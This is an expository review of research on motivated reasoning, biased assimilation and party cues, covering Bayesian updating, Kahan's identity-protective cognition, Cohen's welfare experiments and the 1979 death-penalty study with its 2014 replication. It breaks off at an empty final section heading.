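# Motivated Reasoning and Biased Assimilation in Judging Contested Claims

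## How evidence should change a belief, and what counts as bias

People who already hold a view on a disputed question tend to judge the evidence for it to be better than the evidence against it. Psychologists call this tendency motivated reasoning or biased assimilation, among other names. They have looked for it in political arguments, in health scares, among scientists and, lately, in people deciding between two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. They usually study it using contested claims, which are factual claims that evidence can settle in principle but on which social or political groups disagree. One such claim in the United States is that humans are the principal cause of global warming.

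Suppose that Daphne, a Democrat, and Rita, a Republican, two characters invented by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, read the same study supporting a contested claim. Daphne had doubted the claim and now thinks it is probably true. Rita was nearly certain that it was false, and still is. Rita may not have dismissed the study. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) stipulates that the two women agree exactly on how strong it is. By simple arithmetic, they can still end up far apart because Rita started out more certain that the claim was false.

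### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's prior belief, or prior, is how probable she thinks a claim is before she sees the evidence at issue. For the arithmetic it helps to write it as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result of the study Daphne and Rita read has a likelihood ratio of 3 if such a study would produce it 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false.

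Daphne and Rita both update as the rule requires. Daphne starts at odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 2, or 60%, so she moves from "probably not" to "probably". Rita starts at odds of 1 to 100. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 100, which takes her from 1% to 3%.

A likelihood ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) calls an observation diagnostic to the degree that its ratio differs from 1. Much of what people offer as support is barely diagnostic. For example, one hot week in July fits the claim about warming, but July would have hot weeks even without warming.

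One argument for following Bayes' rule is based on accuracy. A forecaster's accuracy can be scored by giving her stated probability *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the claim turns out true and *p*² if it turns out false. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) reports a proof by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that a forecaster whose probabilities break the laws of probability receives a larger penalty than she had to. It also cites a result that other ways of updating need larger samples, on average, to become as accurate as Bayes' rule.

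Bayes' theorem specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one, and much of the research on bias concerns how people do that. Kahan gives the example of a man who is convinced that humans are not warming the planet. When the US National Academy of Sciences issues a report to the contrary, he infers that its members cannot know much about climate. He has used his prior belief to set the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem does not rule this out, and psychologists disagree about whether it is irrational, but it makes mistakes harder to correct.

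How much harder depends on the size of the discount. If Rita starts at odds of 1 to 100 and reads independent studies that each deserve a likelihood ratio of 3, five of them carry her past even odds. If her distrust of unwelcome results shrinks each ratio to 1.5, she needs twelve, and if it shrinks them to 1, no number of studies will be enough. This may reconcile two statements about people who reason this way. Kahan writes in the 2016 essay that such a person will necessarily fail to correct a mistaken belief, which fits a total discount. *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm (PMRP)*, a page from his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes such a person as eventually reaching more accurate beliefs, but more slowly, which fits a partial discount.

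### Four things a researcher can measure

A psychologist who suspects Rita of bias could ask her to grade the study, ask what she now believes, compare that belief with her earlier one, or check her final answer against the truth. Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), lists signs that researchers have used for the same bias: ratings of how convincing a piece of information is, judgments of how far to trust its source, and opposed groups moving further apart.

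The measures can give conflicting results. A third reader, Tess, starts where Daphne does but badly wants the claim to be true, so she treats a study that deserves a ratio of 3 as if it deserved 10. The last two columns use the forecaster's penalty, where lower is better.

| Reader | Belief before | Ratio she gives the study | Belief after | Change | Penalty if claim is true | Penalty if claim is false |
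|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | 33% | 3 | 60% | +27 points | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Rita | 1% | 3 | 3% | +2 points | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Tess | 33% | 10 | 83% | +50 points | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Only Tess has misjudged the evidence, and only the rating shows it. A researcher who looked at beliefs after reading would pick out Rita as the odd one, and so would a researcher who looked at change in percentage points, although Rita tripled her odds just as Daphne did. If the claim is true, Tess ends up closest to the truth and Rita, who weighed the study correctly, ends up furthest from it. If the claim is false, the order reverses. Whether a person is right about a single claim therefore reveals little about how they treated the evidence.

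The same problem arises with groups. Kahan extends his example to three Democrats and three Republicans, all of whom think the study deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of the Republicans had already seen the study. Their priors already reflect it, so they correctly give it a ratio of 1 the second time and do not change their beliefs. On his figures, the gap between the parties' average beliefs grows from 38 to about 55 percentage points, even though nobody has interpreted the evidence to favor a party. A researcher who saw only the widening gap could not tell whether bias had caused it.

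Bias can also affect how people rate evidence, even when they update their beliefs correctly from those ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a proposal that wishes cannot directly influence this updating. On that view, people have some freedom in what they read and how they judge it, but once they have judged it, the belief simply follows. The proposal is unsettled. If it is right, an unbalanced change in belief only reflects what happened earlier, and researchers would do better to study how people judge evidence.

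### The matched-evidence design

Most experimenters who want to show bias ask people for a rating and control what they rate. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected 51 American experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, that share one design. The researcher recruits people from both sides of a political divide and writes two descriptions of a study that differ only in the result. Each result is congenial to one side, meaning that it supports what those people already believe or want to believe, and uncongenial to the other. The researcher usually randomizes which version each participant reads, or the order if they read both. Participants then rate the quality of the study. In a variant, the text describes a policy and the researcher changes only which party supports it.

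The reasoning rests on invariance, a principle from rational choice theory that a judgment should not change when only irrelevant details change. How well somebody drew a sample does not depend on what the sample showed. If people rate the same method higher when they like the result, something other than the method is affecting their rating.

Testing people on both sides protects the comparison from a flaw in the materials. If one ending is a little more believable than the other, whatever the reader's politics, the gap between congenial and uncongenial grades grows on the side that likes that ending and shrinks by about as much on the other side. Averaging the two gaps roughly cancels the flaw. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments whose participants read different persuasive essays for each position, because one essay may be better than the other. They also left out experiments that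 asked only for people's general attitudes after reading, because those attitudes partly reflect what people believed beforehand, as Rita's case shows.

Kahan prefers to show each person one ending rather than both. People who have just stated an opinion on a heated question and then see evidence against it may deny that it moved them, to avoid looking ill-informed. Comparing separate groups that each saw only one ending avoids putting people in that position.

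Even a clean result from this design is not enough to show an error. Suppose supporters of a claim grade a study's method 6 out of 7 when its result supports the claim and 4 when it doesn't. The result clearly affects their grade, but without knowing what grade the method deserves, we can't tell whether they are too harsh on the unwelcome result, too lenient on the welcome one, or both. To find out, researchers need a baseline, such as the grades of a control group that doesn't know the result. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that included such a group. These grades are still opinions about quality, so they are better evidence of how knowing the result shifts people's grades than of what grade the method deserves. A problem with a correct answer provides a stricter baseline. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* deals with tasks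 of this sort, in which people draw a conclusion from numerical data and researchers can score it as right or wrong.

The effects of prior beliefs are hard to separate from those of motivation because partisans usually believe what they want to believe. A reader who finds a result very surprising may suspect, perhaps rightly, that the study has a fault the summary left out. Ditto and colleagues concede that explanations of this type are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely". Close matching, and questions about quality instead of conclusions, make them less plausible but don't eliminate them.

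Hahn and Harris ask for more still. Before a psychologist concludes that a bias damages people's beliefs, they argue, he should show that the judgments are off on average, that this holds over a wide range of cases, and that it costs accuracy, in the sense that some available procedure would do better. Their reason comes from statistics, where the average squared error of an estimate breaks into two parts:

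mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the difference between the estimate's long-run average and the truth, and variance is how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Suppose that 40% of a population carries a disease and a doctor tests five people at random. The share of positives in her sample is an unbiased estimate, with a mean squared error of 0.048. If she adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative before calculating the share, which is equivalent to starting with a prior that treats every share as equally likely, her estimate shifts slightly towards one half on average. It is now biased, but it is a much better estimate because its mean squared error is only about 0.025.

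Most experiments with matched evidence fall short of this standard because they test how people respond to one or two documents and don't follow their beliefs over the long run. That seems a fair objection to citing them as proof that people are irrational. It is a weaker objection to the narrower conclusion that people rate the same method differently depending on the result.

### Confirmation bias and the narrower terms

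Most readers will know all this as confirmation bias. Nickerson treats it as a generic concept, covering many ways in which people unwittingly seek or interpret evidence to suit a belief or hypothesis they already have. A defence lawyer who deliberately presents only the evidence for her client does not count. People can show the bias even when they don't care about the answer. In the work by Peter Wason that made the idea famous, participants tried to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, and many tested only examples that fitted their guess, though they had no stake in what the rule was. Hahn and Harris point out that the term first referred to this search strategy and then broadened until it overlapped heavily with motivated reasoning, though motives played no part in the original finding.

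The term "motivated reasoning" covers several processes, and the evidence for them differs considerably. A pooled analysis of 67 experiments found that people were on average almost twice as likely to choose information that fit their views as information that didn't, though some of the experiments found the reverse. The evidence for selective memory is weaker. Hutmacher and colleagues read a 1999 meta-analysis by Alice Eagly and others as showing that people remember congenial information slightly better, while Hahn and Harris put the overall effect in the same analysis at zero. These behaviors are also hard to interpret, because a partisan might avoid an opponent's article because it is unpleasant or study it closely to refute it, and either could be called motivated. Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that the clearest test is how people evaluate evidence already in front of them.

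The narrower terms are more useful because each names something researchers can observe. In biased assimilation, people rate welcome evidence as more convincing or better made than unwelcome evidence of equal quality. In attitude polarization, people with opposing beliefs move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In disconfirmation bias, people put extra time and work into refuting arguments they dislike.

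Unlike all of these, motivated reasoning is a causal claim that a wish to reach a particular conclusion shaped the reasoning. No rating or change of belief can establish that by itself. In Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that this explanation easily becomes circular, as when we say a man believes something because it was useful to him and our evidence is that believing it was useful. He recommends naming the mechanism and showing that it operated.

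## Motivated reasoning and the protection of group identity

The social psychologist Ziva Kunda had already proposed a mechanism of the kind Kahan asks for. Critics in the 1970s had objected that prior beliefs could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning equally well. Kunda (1990) answered them in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by explaining how motives could affect reasoning.

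### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

Accuracy goals generally make people think harder. In work by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their verdict in a simulated murder trial were less influenced by the evidence they read first, but only if they knew before reading any evidence that they would have to justify the verdict. Thinking harder can also make judgments worse. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person were more influenced by irrelevant details about that person.

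Kunda argues that a directional goal changes what comes to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university searches her memory for support and recalls more of her successes than her failures. She may also come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic life. But she can believe it only if she can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The case looks fair to her because she doesn't notice that she searched only part of what she knows. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this.

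Her most direct evidence concerns how people see themselves. She and two colleagues led some extraverts and introverts to believe that extraversion was an advantage, and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their self-descriptions toward the trait they had been led to see as advantageous, but the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In related studies, people who had learned of the benefits of introversion recalled their own introverted episodes faster and listed more of them. Existing views also limited how far political attitudes shifted. People whom experimenters had induced to endorse a law restricting free speech opposed it less than others did, but they still opposed it.

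A skeptic could reply that praising introversion reminds people of quiet evenings whether or not they want to be introverts. Kunda acknowledges that few of the studies she reviews were designed to test the mechanism, and that much of their support for it is indirect.

### The identity-protective cognition thesis

Kunda's theory leaves open why anyone would want a particular answer about nuclear waste or gun control, where most people have little personally at stake. Kahan's answer is that they want to stay in good standing with the people they depend on. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning with the goal of keeping one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, give an argument for it that runs roughly as follows:

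1. Opposing positions on some fact come to signal membership in rival groups and loyalty to them.
2. An individual who gets such a fact wrong pays nothing for the mistake, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to affect the risk or the policy.
3. An individual who departs from her group's position may pay heavily, in lost trust, stigma or even lost income.
4. She therefore tends to fit whatever evidence she meets to the position of her group.

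If the argument is right, reasoning in ways that protect one's group identity makes sense for each person but harms the public as a whole. Everyone would benefit if the public converged on the truth about climate change, but no single citizen benefits from changing her mind alone.

Kahan and his coauthors apply this thesis only to some disputed facts, because "very few facts amenable to empirical investigation ever become symbols of group identity." Americans do not split along party lines, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or over the health risk of radiation from cell phones. Where no such conflict exists, Kahan and his coauthors expect people at all levels of scientific knowledge to mostly reach the conclusions that the best evidence supports. This restriction makes the thesis easier to test, provided that researchers can identify the symbolic facts by something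 other than the polarization they want to explain. Otherwise the explanation is circular, a problem Kahan himself warns about.

The claim that people suffer no harm from being wrong is convincing for climate change but much less so for medicine. One disputed question is whether vaccinating girls against the human papilloma virus, the main cause of cervical cancer, leads them to have unprotected sex. A parent who wrongly refuses the vaccine exposes her daughter to the disease. If people follow their group because being wrong does them little harm, they should follow it less closely in decisions like this one than in opinions about the economy.

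The argument depends most on its least supported claim, that dissenting from one's group has serious social consequences. Kahan and his colleagues say that these "could be devastating" and cite earlier work by Kahan, but their experiment tests how people of differing numerical skill interpret politically awkward data, not what happens to people who dissent. The argument also has a logical gap. Friends can only punish the opinions that a person expresses, so she could avoid punishment by keeping quiet, or by saying what they want to hear while privately following the evidence. To explain sincere belief, one has to add that pretending is hard to keep up, or that people learn to conform so thoroughly that they do it even when nobody is watching. Kahan and his colleagues seem to have the second explanation in mind when they describe a psychological defense that steers people away from alienating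 beliefs.

### Party endorsement against policy content

The best-known demonstration that people follow their group's position predates the thesis. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with firm opinions about welfare and gave each a newspaper report about a proposed program that he had invented. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, full medical insurance and other help. In the stringent version, it received $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. Almost no real American program at the time was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second.

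The report also stated either that 95% of House Democrats and only 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, or the reverse. The students then rated their support from 1 to 7.

| Students and plan | Democrats back it | Republicans back it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, stringent plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, stringent plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

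Liberals supported even the harsh plan if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the lavish one if Republicans did. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinions, the students said they had given the most weight to the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government, and the least to what "the typical Democrat or Republican believes."

The students in Cohen's second experiment could tell a generous plan from a stringent one. With no party named, liberals preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. They preferred the stringent plan, by 5.00 to 3.20, when Cohen attributed it to Democrats and the generous one to Republicans. In a third experiment, conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't, and recalled about as many details.

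The fourth experiment suggests that the effort went into interpreting the policy in a way that justified the party's position. Cohen described a job-training program to 49 liberal students, told some of them that Democrats opposed it, and asked them all for an editorial, supposedly to inform policymakers. Of those who weren't told the party's position, 76% wrote in favor of the program, while 71% of those who were told wrote against it. The two groups also imagined the program differently. Among those who knew of the Democrats' opposition, 54% portrayed it as mostly stringent, for example as a source of menial labor, compared with 16% of the others. This looks a lot like Kunda's construction of a justification. It also brings the experiment closer to contested claims, because whether a program leads to decent jobs is a question of fact, even if whether to support it is partly a question of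 values.

Cohen lists some limits. His participants were undergraduates, whose politics may be easier to move than those of older adults. Each report gave both parties' positions, so he can't tell loyalty to one's own side from reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The endorsements in the early experiments also came with quotations from politicians, so students may have responded to the arguments in them. A follow-up with 29 liberals dropped the quotations and collected the answers anonymously. Democratic opposition still lowered support for the generous plan, from 5.20 to 4.07, though that left the average student about neutral. This result also matters for Kahan's argument, because the students moved toward their party's position even though nobody could have punished them for their answers.

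### Loyalty or information

A voter can follow her party even if she has no wish to belong and doesn't mind disagreeing with it, because its endorsements are evidence about which policies suit her values. Suppose that half of all welfare plans would suit a liberal student's values, and that Democrats in Congress back 80% of the plans that would and 20% of those that wouldn't. Their endorsement of a plan then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and should raise her probability that the plan suits her from 50% to 80%.

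One odd result in Cohen's first experiment fits this reading. Conservatives preferred the generous plan to the stringent one when Republicans backed it, and liberals slightly preferred the stringent plan when Democrats backed it. Cohen suggests, among other explanations, that people trust a source more when it speaks against its expected bias, which would be a sensible way to treat testimony. This reading less easily explains why details that mattered so much in the second experiment, when students had nothing else to go on, mattered so little when students also saw an endorsement.

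If people treat the party's position as a substitute for knowledge, they should rely on it less when they know more. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, tested this in two large experiments that varied how much people learned about a policy and how hard they thought about it. People relied less on the party when they had information about the policy, but not when they only thought harder. The latter result agrees with Cohen's finding that careful readers followed the party too.

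Researchers writing on an LSE blog (2019) describe a similar result for taxes. Given a choice between a sales tax and an income tax, Democrats supported whichever one their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from the poor. Party positions also mattered less when a policy's ideological meaning was clear from the start.

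These results favor the informational reading but do not settle the question. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a summary of Tappin and McKay's work, reports their caution that some voters may search a policy's details for new signs of what their group would want. For example, a Democrat who learns that a tax falls on the poor also learns what Democrats are expected to think of it.

Other experimenters have instead varied the reason given for the party's position. When partisans learned that lobbyists and donors had influenced it, they followed the party less, though they still thought its arguments were better than the other side's. Voters who treat their party as an adviser should respond this way. Voters who follow it out of loyalty might do the same if the news made them less proud of the party, but the adviser explanation is simpler.

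Partisans also respond to leaders of the opposing party. Hertz (2021) replicated an experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell and found that people revised their policy preferences after learning the positions of leaders on either side. He notes that the original finding fits poorly with earlier research and with the popular idea of partisanship as a drug.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, note that estimates differ substantially between studies, and that a large shift in a survey would mean little if most of it vanished ten minutes later. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* surveyed the same people twice and found that party positions moved them less on issues they had earlier called important. So party positions may have swayed opinion unusually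 easily on Cohen's unfamiliar welfare plans, even though he chose students who cared about welfare.

Party allegiance seems to sway both liberals and conservatives. Ditto and colleagues had reached that conclusion by pooling earlier experiments, but critics objected that those experiments covered an unrepresentative set of issues. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* describes four new experiments that addressed this objection and found mostly similar responses in the two groups.

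### Who counts as an expert, and what the protesters did

Kahan's experiments deal with facts, and he usually sorts people by cultural outlook instead of party. He measures outlook on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to play down environmental risks, while egalitarian communitarians tend to stress them. He calls this pattern of beliefs cultural cognition and treats it as a form of identity-protective cognition.

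Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked why people disagree about matters on which most scientists agree. They surveyed 1,500 American adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. In the experimental part, participants judged whether particular scientists were experts. They were more likely to consider a scientist an expert if the scientist's position fitted their own outlook. If people tally expert opinion this way, two groups can both respect science and still form opposite beliefs about what scientists think.

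The man who discounted the National Academy's report did the same thing, and a person could do it because of her prior beliefs alone, without any wish to please her friends.

One experiment avoids part of this problem because participants judged events they had watched for themselves on film. In *'They Saw a Protest'*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) showed everyone the same video of a demonstration. They told half the viewers that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were protesting against the military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members at a campus recruitment center. As the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"* explains, viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit against the police for breaking up the demonstration, and had to decide whether the protesters had threatened people and blocked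 their way.

Viewers with opposing outlooks who had heard the same story disagreed sharply about what the protesters did. So did viewers who shared an outlook but had heard different stories. The second result is more informative because it rules out the explanation that, for example, hierarchical people object to all protesters. Distrust of a source can't explain the disagreements either. But the experiment doesn't isolate the wish to side with one's group, because viewers might have interpreted ambiguous footage using honest beliefs about how each kind of protester behaves.

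A related finding is the hostile media effect, in which opposed partisans watch the same news coverage and each side thinks it is slanted against them. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported it in 1985 among pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers. Their viewers agreed that the coverage was biased but disagreed about which side it favored, whereas Kahan's viewers disagreed about the events themselves.

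### Removing the threat

If people resist evidence because it threatens their sense of who they are, making the threat easier to bear should reduce the resistance. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this with self-affirmation, an exercise in which people reflect on a value that matters to them. Their first experiment had 72 students with strong views on capital punishment. Some wrote about a trait they valued, such as their sense of humor, and the others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. All then read an invented scientific report against their position.

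Students who had affirmed themselves responded more favorably to the report than the others did, scoring 0.18 against −0.23 on a standardized index that combined opinions of the researchers with views on the death penalty. Their overall attitude to capital punishment shifted by 1.74 points on a 13-point scale, not significantly more than the others' 1.56.

The researchers then tried a stronger treatment on 80 students. They falsely told some that they had scored in the top 5% on a test of social perceptiveness, and told the others nothing. This time, 62% of the praised students moved at least two points toward the report on a 7-point attitude scale, compared with 40% of the rest.

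In a third experiment, 64 committed students read a debate about abortion, wrote about a value that was either important or unimportant to them, and rated the two debaters. Those who wrote about an unimportant value favored the debater on their own side by an average of 1.74 points, compared with 1.00 for those who wrote about an important value. Most of the reliable change came from lower ratings of the debater on their own side. This counts against the idea that affirming an important value merely puts people in an agreeable mood, which would probably raise both debaters' ratings.

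These experiments are a better test of motive than most, because the essay about a sense of humor contained no information about capital punishment or abortion. Prior beliefs alone can't easily explain why it changed people's ratings. But the samples were small, several of the differences only just reached statistical significance, and the first experiment had failed to produce the main result of the second. The essay also raised people's self-regard without changing the social consequences of dissent. So even if the findings are sound, they support the idea that people protect their self-image, but provide little evidence about whether people fear their friends' disapproval.

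Later political research gives more reason to doubt the effects of self-affirmation. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, brought together studies by separate teams that used different affirmation exercises and measured outcomes ranging from policy attitudes to factual beliefs. The teams consistently found that affirmation had little effect.

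## Biased assimilation of mixed evidence

In the self-affirmation experiments on capital punishment, each student read a single report, which contradicted the student's own view. In an older experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two reports, one favoring each side. They predicted that both groups would find support for their views in this mixed evidence. The experiment is still the standard demonstration of biased assimilation.

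### Two invented studies of deterrence

Guess and Coppock (2020), in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, set out the procedure and reproduce the original results. The researchers began by surveying 151 Stanford undergraduates in class. They asked whether the students favored capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then chose 48 students whose answers were strong and consistent, half of them in favor of the death penalty and half against. Each student went through these steps:

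1. The student read a card giving the result of one study, then rated how far it had changed her views on capital punishment and on its deterrent effect, from −8 to 8.
2. She read a second card describing the study's method and some criticisms of it.
3. She rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, again from −8 to 8, and wrote a short explanation.
4. She rated the change in her views again.
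5. She repeated all of this for a second study, which used a different method and had the opposite result.

Both studies were fictitious. One compared murder rates in neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared rates before and after a state introduced it.

The evidence in these studies was not strong. In a version of the neighboring-states study that Guess and Coppock adapted for modern readers, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs. If the death penalty made no difference, chance alone would produce at least eight such pairs about one time in eighteen. The average rates were also close, at 1.77 murders per 100,000 people in the death-penalty states and 1.66 in their neighbors. Critics objected that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite, and the researchers replied that they had found the same pattern in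 seven of another ten. A careful reader on either side could find fault with such a study.

In 1979 the students found fault mainly with the study they disliked. These are their average ratings:

| Rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the pro-deterrence study | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the anti-deterrence study | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Convincingness of the pro-deterrence study | 1.4 | −2.1 |
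| Convincingness of the anti-deterrence study | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the anti-deterrence study for quality and 3.2 points higher for convincingness. Opponents rated the anti-deterrence study higher, by 1.8 and 2.2 points respectively. All four differences were statistically significant.

The written explanations followed the same pattern. One supporter complained that an anti-deterrence study had covered too short a period, while an opponent commented on the same study that nobody had produced strong evidence against the researchers. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), two of whom had conducted the original experiment, later wrote in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* that the students noticed obvious weaknesses in the methods but used them to discount a result only when it conflicted with what they already believed.

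Lord and his coauthors say that people accept welcome evidence "at face value". The ratings suggest that people were less enthusiastic than that, since the highest average was 1.5 on a scale that went up to 8.

After seeing only the results, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment reported that their views had moved in the direction of the evidence. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points toward capital punishment after the pro-deterrence result and 0.7 points away from it after the anti-deterrence result. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points toward it and 0.9 points away. After reading the details and criticisms, however, each side reported moving further toward its original position, by nearly the same amount whichever result the study had found. Supporters reported shifts toward capital punishment of 0.8 points for the pro-deterrence study and 0.7 for the anti-deterrence study,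 while opponents reported shifts against it of 0.9 and 0.8.

Over the two studies, supporters reported a net shift of 1.5 points toward capital punishment and opponents a net shift of 1.7 points against it. Lord and his coauthors took this as evidence of attitude polarization, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found it.

### Why the researchers swapped the methods

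Lord and his coauthors swapped the results of the two studies so that a preference for one research method would not look like bias toward one side. Half the students read that the before-and-after study supported deterrence and the neighboring-states study did not, and the other half read the reverse. If the before-and-after study had always supported deterrence, supporters who simply thought before-and-after comparisons were better science than comparisons between states would have seemed to favor their own side. With the swap, if every student gave the before-and-after study two extra points, those points would raise the pro-deterrence rating in half the cases and the anti-deterrence rating in the other half, so they would cancel out. The researchers also varied which result came first.

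People still rate the same method differently when it produces different results, which is much stronger evidence of bias than the reported changes in belief.

The experiment still has several weaknesses. It had only 48 participants, all from one university, and covered only one topic. The researchers chose people with strong views, so the results are weak evidence about the other two thirds of the class. They also seem to have alternated the versions between whole sessions instead of assigning them randomly to individuals.

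The reported shifts may also be unreliable. The students had declared firm opinions before they were asked how far contrary evidence had moved them, and Kahan warns that people may hide a change of mind in that situation.

The experiment also had no neutral readers to provide a baseline.

In their study of the hostile media effect, Vallone and his coauthors showed 144 students, including a neutral group, news coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average, pro-Arab students 6.7 and neutral students 3.8. The pro-Arab students were much further from the neutral students than the pro-Israeli students were. But the neutral students' rating was itself below 5, the point marked as fair, and nobody knows whether it was accurate.

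This result seems to contradict the earlier one, because partisans found mixed news coverage hostile instead of finding support in it. Vallone and his coauthors attribute this reaction partly to biased assimilation. A person who has spent years accepting the evidence for her side and picking apart the rest will believe that most of the good evidence supports her, so a program that gives both sides equal weight will look slanted to her.

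Guess and Coppock also object to the term "biased assimilation." The ratings people give a study don't show how much it changes their beliefs. A doctor can call a trial sloppy and still come away thinking that the drug is slightly more likely to work. Low ratings are also compatible with honest reasoning from a strong prior. Gerber and Green (1999) examine this possibility in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, using a formal model of both Bayesian and biased learning.

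### The ratings in later experiments

In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online as part of a larger experiment. Of the 118 people who read one study on each side, 50 supported capital punishment and 68 opposed it. The studies had updated dates and figures, and participants answered with on-screen sliders.

The difference in ratings appeared again. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.24 points higher for quality and 4.10 points higher for convincingness, while opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 2.81 points higher for quality and 2.22 points higher for convincingness. The gap in quality ratings between the study that supported participants' views and the one that opposed them averaged about 3.0 points across the two sides, compared with about 2.5 in 1979.

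The online readers rated the studies' quality about two points higher on average than the Stanford students did. Online opponents gave even the unwelcome study −0.56, compared with −2.1 from the Stanford opponents. The gap between the two studies is more stable than any single rating, so the Stanford opponents' −0.3 for the study on their own side is weak evidence that they were indifferent to it.

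The reported changes in belief matched the original less closely. This table gives the average reported shift in belief that capital punishment deters crime, with positive numbers meaning a shift toward deterrence:

| What participants had just read | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-deterrence result | +1.9 | +3.04 | +0.7 | +0.19 |
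| Anti-deterrence result | −0.9 | −0.28 | −1.6 | −3.37 |
| Details of the pro-deterrence study | +0.7 | +2.64 | −1.0 | −1.26 |
| Details of the anti-deterrence study | +0.7 | +0.12 | −0.8 | −2.19 |

In both years, each side reported a net shift toward its own position. The net shifts after reading the details were nearly twice as large in 2014, and Guess and Coppock think the sliders may be the reason.

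Sliders don't explain two other differences as easily. In 1979 an unwelcome result on its own moved people noticeably toward the other side, but in 2014 it barely moved them. After reading the details, people in 2014 still reported much larger shifts from the welcome study than from the unwelcome one, whereas in 1979 the two shifts were about equal. The first difference may be noise, since it is only about half a point on each side. Guess and Coppock's description of their results as "astonishingly close to the original" fits the ratings better than the individual shifts.

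Guess and Coppock thought the replication confirmed the original data but not the original conclusion. When they instead compared people they had randomly assigned different amounts of evidence for each side, they found that beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence.

Other researchers have found the difference in ratings with other materials. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) reported substantial biased assimilation in four studies using essays on two controversial issues. Readers' ratings also correlated with how much they said their attitudes had changed. Essays are a weaker test than matched studies. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) reported two experiments in which people spent longer examining arguments that contradicted their prior beliefs and judged those arguments to be weaker.

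The broadest evidence comes from the 51 matched experiments that Ditto and colleagues pooled. The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how favorably people rated it was 0.245. If equal numbers of people read welcome and unwelcome versions, this corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between the two groups' ratings. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). With these results, the small sample and single topic of the 1979 experiment are no longer good reasons to doubt that people rate welcome evidence more favorably. The effect is also small enough that other influences, including the quality of the evidence, can still affect the ratings a lot.

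### Considering the opposite

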